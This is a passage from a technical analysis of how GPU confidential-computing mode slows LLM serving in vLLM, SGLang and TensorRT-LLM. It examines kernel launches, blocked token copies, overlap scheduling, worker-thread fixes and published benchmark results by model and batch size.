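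The rule of 12 microseconds per launch underestimates the time that confidential mode added to the imitation decode program, which makes 181 launches per step in eager mode. The time per step rose from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds, an increase of 3,714 microseconds, or 20.5 per launch. The rule gives an increase of about 2,200 microseconds, or 60% of the measured one.

Any overlap between CPU and GPU work widens the gap between the predicted and measured step times. The 181 launches should take about 2,840 microseconds at 15.7 microseconds each, and the GPU's work takes about 2,500. With full overlap, a step would last a little over 2,840 microseconds. With no overlap, it would last about 5,340, which is still a millisecond less than the measured time.

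Launches in the imitation program must therefore have taken longer than those in the basic timing test, or there were more of them. The program uses cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library, which can split one multiplication into more than one GPU function. About 300 launches at 12 microseconds each would account for the added time. The copy at the end of each step may also have taken longer in eager mode. Overhead from the GPU's debug mode, which Asad and Grunseid used for some of their tracing, is another possible cause.

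A smaller version of the program matches the basic timing test much more closely. It runs eight functions and then picks the most likely token, which takes nine launches. Replacing these with a single graph launch reduced the step from 172.6 to 45.2 microseconds, apparently in confidential mode. The eight launches saved therefore took about 15.9 microseconds each, close to the 15.7 measured directly.

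The cost per launch therefore seems to vary with the program. If each launch added 20.5 microseconds, the 2.28 milliseconds added to Qwen3.5-9B would correspond to about 111 launches instead of 185. Some of the delay may also not come from launches. Yin and Wang attribute most of vLLM's performance loss on a B300 to small copies that block the CPU.

For a single B200, 12–20 microseconds of added time per launch is a safer rough estimate than a fixed 12. A step with 200 launches would then take 2.4–4 milliseconds longer if the GPU has to wait for those launches. That would lengthen a 5-millisecond step by 48–80% and a 40-millisecond step by 6–10%. Asad and Grunseid expect the overhead in their vLLM test to fall from 50% toward 15% at the batch sizes that real services use, but they projected this from the fixed cost per step rather than measuring it.

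### Why servers record only part of a step

A recorded graph repeats the same operations on data of the same shape, but a server's work changes constantly as requests of different lengths arrive and finish. One batch may also combine prefill for a new request with decode for others. Attention is the hardest part to record because it depends on the length of each request's earlier text.

Serving programs therefore often use piecewise graphs to record the operations between attention steps, and launch attention separately. vLLM's piecewise graphs leave out attention by default, according to a reply in the vLLM forum thread *Cudagraph in V1*. Each layer then needs at least one launch for attention and another for the next recorded piece.

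vLLM can record a whole step in some cases. vLLM's *CUDA Graphs*, part of its documentation, describes a mode that switches between full and piecewise graphs depending on the batch. If the attention software can't support the requested mode, vLLM uses the closest one that works. For example, according to *Question about full cudagraph of FlashAttention-v2*, another forum thread, that widely used attention library supports full graphs only when every request in the batch has the same number of new tokens. Ordinary decode meets this condition, but a batch that mixes prefill and decode does not.

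This is another reason to doubt the figure of 185 launches. Asad and Grunseid describe vLLM's decode as piecewise but don't report the graph setting. If vLLM recorded full graphs for decode in their test, it would have made far fewer launches, and most of the 2.28 milliseconds must have come from something else.

SGLang, the other main serving program in these studies, has recently extended graphs to prefill. *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026), from LMSYS, the organization behind SGLang, describes "breakable" graphs, which divide prefill into recorded segments and are now the default. SGLang builds them 3.8–5.2 times faster than its earlier piecewise graphs because they need no compilation. With some attention software, it can also record all of prefill in one graph by padding requests to a fixed size.

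Using graphs for prefill can greatly shorten the time to first token in both normal and confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid tested this in SGLang with 16 concurrent requests to Nemotron-3-Super, a 120-billion-parameter model. The average time to first token fell from 1,058 to 355 milliseconds in normal mode and from 1,114 to 380 milliseconds in confidential mode. Decode throughput barely changed because SGLang was already using graphs for decode.

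### Running without graphs

Turning graphs off is costly in either mode. Asad and Grunseid also ran Qwen3.5-9B in vLLM's eager mode:

| vLLM setting | Normal (tokens/s) | Confidential (tokens/s) | Throughput loss | Added time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With graphs | 1,772 | 1,179 | 33% | 2.3 milliseconds |
| Eager | 246 | 127 | 48% | 30.5 milliseconds |

Without graphs, the model ran at about a seventh of its speed in normal mode and a ninth in confidential mode. At 12 microseconds per launch, about 2,500 launches per step would account for the added 30.5 milliseconds. Verma and Drean say a step can involve hundreds to thousands of launches, so that number is possible, but other delays probably contributed. In their own tests, running vLLM in eager mode instead of with its default graphs raised the decode overhead by 25–35 percentage points.

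Most operators can avoid this launch overhead by keeping graphs on. Some research tools can't, because they have to read or change a model's internal values between operations. Verma and Drean describe interpretability software, used to study how a model reaches its answers, that had to run in eager mode, without graphs. Measurements from an ordinary chat service are likely to underestimate the overhead for this kind of work.

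## Blocked copies and lost overlap while generating tokens

CUDA graphs remove most of the launches from a decode step, but the CPU still has to copy the new tokens back from the GPU. Yin and Wang put one step's tokens at about 512 bytes for a batch of 128 requests. In normal mode, a server copies them in the background while the GPU works on the next step. In confidential mode, the copy can block the CPU and leave the GPU without work at every step.

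### How a server hides the copy

The CPU needs the new tokens to turn them into text and to check whether any answer has finished. The serving program's scheduler then chooses which requests go into a later batch. The simplest design runs every step in order. AWS's *Async Scheduling and Async Execution*, which documents vLLM on Amazon's own AI chips, describes this synchronous mode as a strictly sequential pipeline, where the scheduler picks requests before the engine runs the model on them.

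The GPU sits idle while the CPU works, but it doesn't need to. The new tokens are already in GPU memory, so the GPU can start the next step before the CPU receives them. This technique is called asynchronous scheduling in vLLM and the overlap scheduler in SGLang. To do this, vLLM requests the copy of the new tokens as "non-blocking" and gives it a separate CUDA stream.

Suppose the GPU is running step 10 in normal mode. The CPU queues a copy of step 10's tokens, and the call returns immediately. The CPU then prepares and queues step 11. When step 10 ends, the GPU starts step 11 right away while a copy engine sends step 10's tokens to the CPU. The CPU processes them and prepares step 12 while the GPU is still running step 11.

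In confidential mode, the CPU requests the same copy, but the call doesn't return until the tokens have gone through the bounce buffer and the CPU has decrypted them. Step 10 ends while the scheduler is still blocked in the call, so the GPU has nothing queued and goes idle. The CPU can process the tokens, prepare step 11 and launch it only after the call returns.

Verma and Drean describe the blocked copy this way, and NVIDIA confirms that confidential mode can make many copies "effectively synchronous". Yin and Wang found that PyTorch, the library that most of this software runs on, accepts the non-blocking option in confidential mode, but the calling thread waits for the whole transfer.

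The lost time is mostly the CPU's ordinary work, which the server can no longer hide:

- with overlap: time per step ≈ GPU time or CPU time, whichever is longer
- without overlap: time per step ≈ GPU time + CPU time + copy

If the GPU takes 5 milliseconds per step and the CPU takes 3, a step takes 5 milliseconds with overlap and a little over 8 without it. Losing the overlap therefore cuts the server's throughput by more than a third, even if the copy itself takes only a few hundredths of a millisecond.

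### SGLang on one B200

Asad and Grunseid measured SGLang with two models on a single B200. Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters, ran with overlap on. The much larger Nemotron-3-Super is partly built on Mamba, a design that carries a running state from each token to the next, and SGLang turns overlap off for it in both modes.

| Requests at once | Qwen3-8B, normal (tokens/s) | Qwen3-8B, confidential (tokens/s) | Loss | Nemotron, normal (tokens/s) | Nemotron, confidential (tokens/s) | Loss |
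|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3,828 | 2,513 | 34.4% | 1,195 | 1,161 | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6,931 | 4,534 | 34.6% | 1,930 | 1,884 | 2.4% |
| 64 | 11,137 | 6,805 | 38.9% | 2,637 | 2,592 | 1.7% |

With 64 requests, Qwen3-8B's time per output token rose from 5.48 to 8.28 milliseconds. The share of time the GPU was busy fell from 74% to 57%, and its power draw fell from 687 to 543 watts. Both drops are consistent with the GPU waiting for the CPU.

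Qwen3-8B's performance loss rose slightly with larger batches. If the delay per step were fixed, it would have taken up a smaller share of each step as the steps got longer. The CPU probably has more work per step when there are more requests, and without overlap all of that work delays the GPU.

The models differ in more than overlap, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of overlap. Nemotron's steps take 12–22 milliseconds, so the same added delay is a smaller percentage of each step. But this can't explain the whole difference. Adding Qwen3-8B's 2.8-millisecond delay to Nemotron's step at 64 requests would have reduced throughput by about 11%, but the measured loss was 1.7%.

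Nemotron's 2% also understates what an operator would lose on most models, because its unprotected server couldn't overlap steps either and so had no overlap to lose. Asad and Grunseid attribute the remaining delay to about 11 microseconds of encryption setup, which would be too small to measure. But time per output token rose by 0.33, 0.35 and 0.36 milliseconds at their three loads, and such a steady increase looks like a real fixed delay of about a third of a millisecond per step.

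Asad and Grunseid then tested a version of SGLang with fixes for confidential mode. The main fix moves the copy to a separate worker thread so the scheduler doesn't wait for it. The others stop requesting pinned memory and replace the unreliable event timers. They ran the patched server with a third model, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-72B. With 1 to 32 requests at once, the loss ranged from −0.2% to 0.6%. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%, with 4,096 input and 1,024 output tokens. Their summary figure of "under 1%" fits the first set of tests but is below the median loss in the second.

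Qwen2.5-72B is much larger than Qwen3-8B, so it would probably have lost less even without the fixes. A before-and-after comparison elsewhere in the paper is better evidence. There, the fixes cut the time per output token in confidential mode from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as in normal mode. Asad and Grunseid don't name the model, but both times are close to those of Qwen3-8B with 64 requests.

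Park and Thans (2026), in *An Empirical Study of LLM Serving in Confidential GPUs*, also found large losses in SGLang. When all requests were available from the start, SGLang lost 3–66% of its throughput, often more than 20%, while vLLM lost 1–13%. When requests arrived over time, queues made the delays worse, and the overhead in total response time was often twice that in throughput.

### When overlap slows vLLM down

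Yin and Wang tested the same model in vLLM with overlap on and off, in both normal and confidential mode. In the Qwen3.6-27B test described earlier, with 128 requests at once on one B300, overlap saved 2.9 milliseconds per token in normal mode but added 4.2 milliseconds in confidential mode.

Blocked copies alone would explain why overlap doesn't help, but not why it reduces performance. Yin and Wang attribute the extra loss to the work of attempting overlap. The server still sets up separate streams and starts several transfers, which then compete for one secure channel. With overlap off, the server finishes one small copy before it starts anything else.

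An operator can turn overlap off with the flag `--no-async-scheduling`. In this test, the flag raised confidential throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 for the unprotected server with overlap on. It therefore recovered 57% of the throughput that confidential mode took away:

(4,104 − 3,550) / (4,522 − 3,550) = 554 / 972 = 57%

On an H200, overlap raised throughput by 10% in normal mode, from 3,174 to 3,497 tokens per second. It made almost no difference in confidential mode, where the server produced 3,106 tokens per second with overlap and 3,133 without. Yin and Wang think the copies block on both the H200 and the B300, but that the same delays matter more on the B300 because it computes faster.

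Other standard optimizations besides overlap can also backfire. Park and Thans found that PyTorch's compiler, which combines GPU functions, sped up both serving programs in normal mode but slowed SGLang in confidential mode. Chunked prefill, which splits a long prompt into pieces so that other requests can run in between, increased the overhead because each piece adds another round of encrypted communication.

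### Moving the wait to a worker thread

Turning overlap off sacrifices its advantage, so Yin and Wang also wrote a patch of about 30 lines that preserves overlap. As in the patched SGLang, a worker thread makes the blocking copy. Python normally runs only one thread at a time, but other threads can run while one waits inside the GPU driver, so the main thread can prepare and launch the next step during the copy.

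Yin and Wang tested this patch in a separate set of runs on new VMs. The table shows throughput in tokens per second for all their tests of the two fixes that include a measured unprotected baseline:

| Test on one B300 | Confidential, default | Confidential, overlap off | Confidential, worker thread | Normal, default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, 128 requests, first test | 3,550 | 4,104 | – | 4,522 |
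| Qwen3.6-27B, 128 requests, new VMs | 3,629 | 3,856 | 3,942 | 4,653 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 512 requests, new VMs | 5,026 | 5,004 | 5,518 | 6,020 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3,981 | 4,296 | – | 5,282 |

On the new VMs, with the same model and number of requests, the flag recovered only 22% of the gap, rather than 57%. With 512 requests it recovered nothing, so at that load overlap was useless on the B300 but not harmful, as on the H200. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, Yin and Wang report that the flag recovers about 80% of the loss, but their unprotected baseline also has overlap off. Compared with the fastest unprotected server, the flag recovers 24%.

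The worker thread did better than the flag in both tests. With 512 requests, it recovered 492 of the 994 tokens per second lost in confidential mode, or 49%, although according to the paper's abstract it "recovers up to 92%" in runs with many requests. The 92% matches the patched server's throughput as a share of the unprotected server's (5,518 / 6,020). Phala's *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) presents the result more clearly, as within 8.3% of the unprotected server.

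Yin and Wang call the worker-thread result "qualified" because they had to return the B300 before they could repeat it. They later adapted the patch for an H200, where it raised throughput with confidential computing on by 6–7% with 64 to 512 requests. This supports the idea behind the patch but doesn't confirm the size of the gain on a B300.

### The disagreement over the cause

Yin and Wang blame small copies for vLLM's slowdown, while Asad and Grunseid blame kernel launches. Yin and Wang profiled Qwen3.6-27B after it had warmed up, when confidential mode raised the time per output token from 21.5 to 30.2 milliseconds. Nearly all the added time was in one PyTorch operation, which allocates new pinned memory and copies its contents to the GPU. The profile contained 1,138 of these calls, and their average time rose from 31.7 to 1,389 microseconds, a factor of 44. The increase of about 1,357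 microseconds per call gives:

1,138 × 1,357 microseconds = 1.54 seconds

The total slowdown in the profile was 1.56 seconds. vLLM makes six calls per decode step to send the GPU short lists of positions in the batch. Together, they would add 8.1 milliseconds per step, close to the measured 8.7.

The numbers agree well but show only where the CPU was waiting, not why. An isolated small copy takes tens of microseconds. Even if each copy had the fixed overhead of 330 microseconds that Yin and Wang estimate, six copies would add only 2 milliseconds per step.

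Yin and Wang also tried to fix the calls directly, with little success. Merging two of the copies into one saved 1.0 millisecond per token. Reusing pinned memory instead of allocating it each time made the server 0.7 milliseconds slower. Two broader redesigns of the copying code saved 0.7 and 0.5 milliseconds.

The most likely reason is that the calls spent most of their time waiting for other work. A profiler counts waiting time as part of whichever call the thread is in. If a copy has to wait for an earlier transfer, or for the GPU to finish the previous step, removing that copy only moves the wait to the next call. Turning overlap off worked better because it changed the order of the work so that fewer transfers were in progress at once.

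The copies themselves may still cause part of the loss, because none of the patches removed all six. Some of the lists probably exist only to support overlap, since the GPU uses them to find tokens that the CPU hasn't received yet. If so, turning overlap off removes some copies as well as some waiting, and the test can't separate the two effects.

Yin and Wang give two weak reasons for ruling out launches. The first is that their chain of 96,000 matrix multiplications ran at normal speed, but the chain was a single CUDA graph, which needs only one launch. The second is that running without graphs slowed both modes equally. They give no figures for this, and it conflicts with tests by Asad and Grunseid and by Verma and Drean, in which overhead was higher without graphs.

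Their other results are stronger evidence. When they set vLLM to record the whole step as one graph, which should have removed most of the launches, it ran slightly slower. (vLLM can fall back to piecewise graphs, so the setting may not have taken full effect.) With overlap off, the server still had to launch the same model, but confidential mode added only 0.36 milliseconds per token. At 12 microseconds each, only about 30 launches could have delayed the GPU. The added time is also almost exactly the delay that Nemotron had in SGLang with overlap off.

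Launches could matter more in Asad and Grunseid's vLLM test, which ran Qwen3.5-9B with a batch of eight. Its steps took 4.5 milliseconds in normal mode, compared with more than 20 for Qwen3.6-27B, so the GPU had less work to keep it busy while the CPU made launches. But Asad and Grunseid explain the added 2.28 milliseconds per step inconsistently, first attributing it entirely to launches and later citing it as an example of what happens without a worker thread for copies.

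Their SGLang results suggest that the copies alone could account for a delay of that size. With 16 requests, each step of Qwen3-8B, a similar model, took about 2.2 milliseconds longer in confidential mode. The paper's summary describes that test as running without graphs, but a later table lists decode as using them. The table is almost certainly right, because a step took only 4.2 milliseconds in normal mode, while vLLM without graphs needed about 32 for a model of similar size. Because decode used a graph, there were few launches for confidential mode to slow down.

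Blocked copies are therefore a much better explanation than launches for a 27-billion-parameter model with a large batch, though both may contribute for a small model with a small batch. Rerunning Asad and Grunseid's vLLM test with `--no-async-scheduling` would help separate the two, but nobody has published that result.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding speeds up generation because one pass of the main model can produce several tokens. A small, fast model or an extra part of the main model proposes the next few tokens. The main model checks them all in one pass and keeps those before the first wrong one.

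Speculative decoding adds exchanges between the CPU and GPU, because the server has to run the guessing step and find out how many guesses were right. Verma and Drean found that it raised the overhead of confidential computing on a single Blackwell GPU from about 21–26% to about 70%. Yin and Wang saw a similar pattern with GLM-4.7-Flash, which predicts several tokens at a time. Confidential mode made it 1.30 to 2.42 times slower, with the largest slowdown for a single user with heavy speculative decoding.

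Speculative decoding can still be worthwhile in confidential mode despite its higher overhead. If Verma and Drean's figures are increases in delay, as most of their decode figures are, confidential mode makes each token take 1.7 times as long with speculation and about 1.25 times as long without it. Speculation then helps if it makes the unprotected model more than about 1.36 times as fast (1.7 / 1.25). A smaller speedup becomes a slowdown in confidential mode, so it is worth testing speculation with the operator's own model and prompts.

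### Which releases include the fixes

A test version of TensorRT-LLM 1.3.0, released in March 2026, added a worker thread for two kinds of speculative decoding and the replacement for event timers, according to NVIDIA's *Releases* page. The notes for the stable version 1.2.0 mention neither change, and NVIDIA was still publishing test versions of 1.3.0 at the end of July. An operator who installed only stable releases would not have had either change by then.

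SGLang's standard releases lacked the worker thread in mid-2026. NVIDIA's benchmark used version 0.5.12 with a separate patch, and Asad and Grunseid measured their 34–39% losses on the unpatched version 0.5.13. They tested the fix on a development branch and wrote that similar patches were only beginning to appear in the main serving projects.

vLLM was further behind. Yin and Wang's worker thread was their own patch, and Verma and Drean reported in June that early work of theirs had reduced the overhead for Google's Gemma by 40% in some experiments. The flag that turns overlap off needs no patch, so vLLM users can try it immediately.

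It is unclear whether SGLang or vLLM has merged a worker thread for confidential mode since the summer of 2026, so the version number alone is not enough to predict the overhead. Operators can check the release notes for an asynchronous device-to-host ("D2H") copy worker and compare throughput with overlap on and off at the load they expect.

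## Inference measured on Hopper GPUs by model size, batch size and load

Launches and blocked copies add time to every step. The same added time causes a smaller percentage slowdown when the step takes longer without protection. In published tests of a single Hopper GPU, throughput losses range from none measurable to more than a third, and much of that range comes from differences in model, software and load.

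In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025) built a private chat system at Stanford and timed models with 3, 8 and 32 billion parameters on an H100 in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues also used an H100, but their figures mostly reflect model loading time.

| Study | GPU and CPU protection | Serving software | Models | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | H100 and H200, CPU protection unclear | vLLM 0.5.4 | Llama 8B and 70B, Phi-3 14B | 0–9% |
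| *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100, SEV-SNP | vLLM 0.8.5 | Llama 2 7B | 4.4–7.5% |
| Biderman and colleagues | H100, SEV-SNP | Not stated | 3B, 8B, 32B | 0.3–22% on average |
| Yang and colleagues | H100, TDX | vLLM | Llama 3 8B | Up to 14% |
| Verma and Drean | H200, TDX | Not stated | Llama 8B and 70B | 8% and 1% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100, TDX | Not stated | Mistral-7B, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10–18% |
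| Schambach and colleagues | H200, TDX | TensorRT-LLM 0.17 | Llama 8B | About 26–39% |

The last two rows give losses as shares of the unprotected throughput, recalculated from the published figures.

### The amortization rule

Suppose a decode step takes time *t* in normal mode and confidential mode adds a fixed time *c*. Then:

- increase in delay = *c* / *t*
- throughput loss = *c* / (*t* + *c*)

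An extra 0.6 milliseconds lengthens a 6-millisecond step by 10% but a 60-millisecond step by 1%. Anything that makes the GPU work longer per step, such as a larger model or a bigger batch, should therefore reduce the percentage overhead.

The 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues allows a simple check. They took conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of chats, and ran them one at a time. Converting their tokens per second into time per token gives:

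| GPU and model | Normal (milliseconds) | Confidential (milliseconds) | Added (microseconds) | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, Llama-3.1-8B | 7.56 | 8.11 | 555 | 6.8% |
| H100, Phi-3-14B | 14.33 | 15.02 | 688 | 4.6% |
| H200, Llama-3.1-8B | 7.53 | 8.26 | 731 | 8.8% |
| H200, Phi-3-14B | 13.70 | 14.61 | 912 | 6.2% |

On each GPU, Phi-3's steps take almost twice as long as Llama's, but the time added by confidential computing is only about a quarter larger, so Phi-3's percentage overhead is lower.

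The added time may grow with the number of layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Phi-3-14B has 40. Dividing the added time by the number of layers gives about 17 microseconds per layer for both models on the H100 and 23 for both on the H200. That would make sense if most of the added time came from commands the CPU sends for each layer. But the close match is probably partly luck, because a 1% error in one of the H100 throughput figures would change the added time by 14–21%.

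The H200's higher overhead may come from its server rather than the GPU. The two GPUs were in different servers, one with 314 GB of CPU memory and the other with 128 GB, and a slower CPU would also increase the overhead.

### Why the near-zero result for a 70B model is weak evidence

Zhu and colleagues conclude that large models have almost no overhead, mainly because the overhead for Llama-3.1-70B was −0.13% on the H100 and 2.29% on the H200. But the model generated only about 2.5 tokens per second on the H100, or one every 403 milliseconds. They had used the bitsandbytes library to compress its weights to four bits each so that the model would fit on one GPU. The compressed weights take up about 35 gigabytes, which an H100 of this type can read in about 9 milliseconds. Each token therefore took more than 40 times as long to generate as the GPU needs to read the weights.

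The compression software, bitsandbytes, is the likely reason. The Hugging Face thread *Errors when serving with vllm* includes a log from a later version of vLLM, with a warning that bitsandbytes "is not fully optimized yet" and can be slower than running the model uncompressed. An extra millisecond would lengthen a 403-millisecond step by about 0.25%, but a 20-millisecond step by 5%.

Verma and Drean provide better evidence that a large model can have a small overhead. On one H200, Llama 3.1 8B lost 8% of its throughput and Llama 3.3 70B lost 1%. The larger model has almost nine times as many parameters and had one eighth of the overhead, which is about what the rule predicts. They don't give the batch size or the raw throughput for this comparison.

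Slow software may also have lowered the percentage overheads for the smaller models in the 2024 study. Llama-3.1-8B has about 16 gigabytes of weights, which the H100 can read in 4.1 milliseconds and the H200 in 3.3. Yet each token took about 7.5 milliseconds on both. Something other than reading GPU memory, probably work on the CPU, must have taken up much of that time. If better software cut the H100's time per token to 5 milliseconds and confidential computing still added 555 microseconds, the overhead would be 11% instead of 7%.

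### Faster steps and larger percentages

Yang and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B in vLLM on an H100 with 16-bit weights and with 4-bit weights. Both versions have the same layers, so comparing them is a cleaner test of the rule than comparing different models. For a single request with a sequence length of 128 tokens, the 4-bit version was 1.32 times as fast in normal mode. Confidential mode made the 16-bit version take 13.5% longer. If it added the same amount of time to the 4-bit version, that version would take 13.5 × 1.32 = 17.8% longer. The measured increase was 16.4%, which is good agreement given that the published speeds have only two digits.

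The rule also helps explain why Schambach and colleagues found such a large overhead on an H200. For a batch of one, the time between tokens rose by 73.9%, compared with about 10% for the same model and GPU type in the 2024 study. Schambach and colleagues used 8-bit weights and TensorRT-LLM, which NVIDIA tunes for its own GPUs, so their steps were probably much shorter.

Short steps can explain only part of the difference. The H200 needs about 1.7 milliseconds to read the 8-bit weights, which take up about 8 gigabytes. A 73.9% increase on a step at least that long means confidential mode added at least 1.2 milliseconds, well above the 0.73 milliseconds in the 2024 study. Version 0.17 of TensorRT-LLM came out long before the fixes for blocked copies, so lost overlap may explain the rest. Nobody has rerun this test with a fixed version.

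Faster hardware increases the relative overhead, as faster software does. Yin and Wang found that the same vLLM setup lost about 10% of its performance to confidential computing on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300.

The overhead that Biderman and colleagues measured fell faster with model size than the rule predicts. With batches of 4 to 16 requests, a 3-billion-parameter model slowed by about 28.5% and an 8-billion-parameter model by 4.6%. The larger model has 2.7 times as many parameters, so a fixed added time should have slowed it by about 11%. Averaged over all batch sizes, the overhead was 22% for the 3B model. The rule therefore predicts about 2% for the 32B model, but the measured overhead was 0.3%.

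One explanation is that the CPU does some of its extra work while the GPU is still busy. During a long step, the CPU may finish preparing the next one in time even in confidential mode, so the extra work adds no delay. The *c* in the rule includes only the time the GPU spends waiting, which can fall to zero as steps get longer.

### Batch size

Larger batches usually reduce the overhead. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, the overhead for Llama 2 7B on an H100 fell from 7.5% to 4.4% as the batch and the input grew. The ETH team explains that the GPU had more arithmetic to do, while the time spent on launches and transfers stayed roughly the same. The test compared confidential and ordinary Azure VMs, each with 40 virtual CPUs.

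The results from Yang and colleagues are less regular. They published speeds relative to a slower serving program, and comparing the same test with confidential mode on and off gives these losses:

| Requests in the batch | 16-bit, 128 tokens | 16-bit, 1,024 tokens | 4-bit, 128 tokens | 4-bit, 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 11% | 14% | 11% |
| 8 | −4% | −2% | 13% | 9% |
| 32 | 8% | 7% | 9% | 4% |
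| 64 | 7% | 3% | 4% | 4% |
| 128 | 13% | 0% | 5% | 4% |

Rounding alone can shift the figures for large batches by three or four percentage points. The negative losses at a batch size of eight are harder to dismiss, because they appeared at all four sequence lengths and each result is the median of three runs. The baseline measurements at that batch size are probably faulty, since the unprotected server's advantage over the slower program dropped sharply between batch sizes of four and eight, while the confidential server's barely changed.

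In another test, Biderman and colleagues found that overhead rose significantly at batch sizes of 32 requests or more. Zhu and colleagues measured the highest rate of requests each server could handle, with vLLM choosing the batch size. On the H100, Phi-3's overhead was 4.6% for single requests and 2.3% at this maximum rate. On the H200, it rose from 6.2% for single requests to 7.4% at the maximum rate.

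The simple rule can't explain an increase, because it treats the added time as fixed. Some of that time probably grows with the batch. The CPU has to process a token for every request, and confidential mode can prevent it from doing so while the GPU works. If *b* is the number of requests, a more realistic version is:

increase in delay = (*c*₀ + *c*₁*b*) / (*t*₀ + *t*₁*b*)

Here *c*₀ and *t*₀ are the fixed parts of the added time and the normal step, and *c*₁ and *t*₁ are the parts that each request contributes. With few requests the increase is close to *c*₀ / *t*₀, and with many it approaches *c*₁ / *t*₁. Larger batches therefore reduce the overhead only if *c*₁ / *t*₁ is smaller than *c*₀ / *t*₀. Which ratio is smaller depends on the model, the CPU and the serving software, so an operator has to measure the overhead at more than one batch size.

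### Prompt length and the first token

Sequence length has little effect on the overhead in Zhu and colleagues' figures, although they also conclude that longer sequences reduce it. For Llama-3.1-8B on the H100, the loss was 7.2% for sequences of up to 100 tokens and 6.7% for sequences of 501 to 1,500. For Phi-3 on the H200, it rose from 5.7% to 6.4%.

One would expect a small effect for single requests of this length. Llama-3.1-8B's KV cache takes up about 0.13 megabytes per token, so 1,500 tokens add only 0.2 gigabytes to the 16 gigabytes of weights that the GPU reads at each step. This makes the step only slightly longer, so the percentage barely changes.

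Prompt length matters more for prefill, where arithmetic grows with every token. Schambach and colleagues found that confidential mode lengthened the time to first token by 38.3% for a 32-token prompt and 11.2% for a 1,024-token prompt. Biderman and colleagues measured less than 1% extra delay with a 32-billion-parameter model and inputs of about 8,000 tokens.

In the 2024 study, the time to first token rose by 18–26% for the two smaller models, much more than the time per token did. The increase was only 5–11 milliseconds, which a person would not notice. Zhu and colleagues attribute it to data transfer between the CPU and GPU, but a prompt of a few hundred tokens is only a few kilobytes, so low bandwidth can't be the reason. Kernel launches are a more likely cause, since serving programs at the time generally ran prefill without CUDA graphs.

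The same study lists an "inter-token latency" of 1.55 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B on the H100, which rose to 1.67 seconds in confidential mode. The model generates 132 tokens per second, so the 1.55 seconds matches the time to generate a whole reply of about 206 tokens and can't be the delay between tokens.

### When the larger model loses more

Wang and colleagues found the opposite effect of model size. They rented a Google Cloud VM with one H100, 26 virtual CPUs and 234 GB of memory, and sent ten requests per second to Mistral-7B and five per second to Qwen3-30B-A3B. In confidential mode, the average time to first token rose by 21.8% for Mistral and 27.8% for Qwen. They suggest that larger models may need more cautious capacity planning in this mode.

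Requests spent most of that delay waiting in a queue. In the closed-loop tests, the unprotected server completed at most 1.54 Mistral requests or 1.01 Qwen requests per second, so requests were arriving five to six times as fast as the server could handle. Even in normal mode, the average time to first token for Mistral was 280 seconds.

Queuing exaggerates a difference in speed. If a request arrives every *a* seconds and the server finishes one every *s* seconds, the *n*th request waits about *n* × (*s* − *a*) seconds. Confidential mode therefore multiplies the wait by:

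(*s* on − *a*) / (*s* off − *a*)

The published speeds imply that both models gave answers of about 1,000 tokens. At that length, the server finished a Mistral request every 0.69 seconds in normal mode and every 0.81 seconds in confidential mode, while a new one arrived every 0.1 seconds. The formula gives a 21% longer wait for Mistral and a 26% longer wait for Qwen. Both figures are within two percentage points of the measured increases, so the queue explains nearly all of those increases.

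Subtracting the time to first token from the total response time excludes the time spent in the queue. Generating the rest of the answer took about 15% longer in confidential mode for both models, rising from 35.2 to 40.4 seconds for Mistral and from 19.9 to 22.8 seconds for Qwen.

Qwen also has shorter steps than Mistral. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, while Mistral uses all 7 billion of its parameters. Batching reduces this advantage because different tokens use different experts, so the GPU has to read more of the weights. Qwen still produced a token for each request about every 20 milliseconds, compared with 35 for Mistral. The amortization rule depends on step length, not total parameter count, so it doesn't predict a lower overhead for Qwen.

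The rule doesn't explain why both overheads are higher than in the 2024 study. Confidential mode added 4.6 milliseconds per token for Mistral and 2.9 for Qwen, several times the 0.6–0.9 milliseconds that Zhu and colleagues measured for single requests. Dividing total throughput by the speed of each request suggests that the server was handling about 50 Mistral or 20 Qwen requests at once. More requests mean more work for the CPU, and new prompts interrupt decode more often. TDX may also account for some of the difference, since it is unclear whether the 2024 study used a confidential VM. Wang and colleagues did not profile the server, so their results can't separate these causes.

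### Saturation

A server is saturated when sending it more requests no longer raises its throughput. Extra requests then only make the queue longer. In the closed-loop tests, Mistral leveled off at 80–100 requests in progress in both modes. Qwen leveled off sooner in confidential mode:

| Requests in progress | Normal (requests/s) | Confidential (requests/s) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 13% |
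| 40 | 1.01 | 0.84 | 17% |
| 50 | 1.01 | 0.84 | 17% |

With 32 requests in progress, Qwen's median time to first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 in normal mode. A small difference in the number of answers a server can generate at once could produce a jump of this size. Suppose it can generate 22 at once in normal mode and 20 in confidential mode, and that they all finish at about the same time:

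- In normal mode, 10 of the 32 requests have to wait. When 22 places become free, those 10 take their places and 12 new requests start immediately. More than half of all requests never wait, so the median delay is short.
- In confidential mode, 12 requests have to wait. When 20 places become free, 12 go to requests that have waited for a whole round of answers and only 8 to new ones. More than half of all requests now wait, so the median delay is about as long as it takes to generate an answer.

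The numbers 22 and 20 are only an illustration, but they fit the other results well. Generating an answer took about 20 seconds, close to the median delay of 20.8 seconds. With 40 requests in progress, most would have to wait in both modes, and the measured gap in time to first token was only 9.7%. The example also explains why Qwen's median response time rose by just 9.1% at that load, while the unprotected server completed 20% more requests than the confidential one. If answers took 9% longer in confidential mode and 10% fewer were in progress, the unprotected server would complete about 20% more requests.

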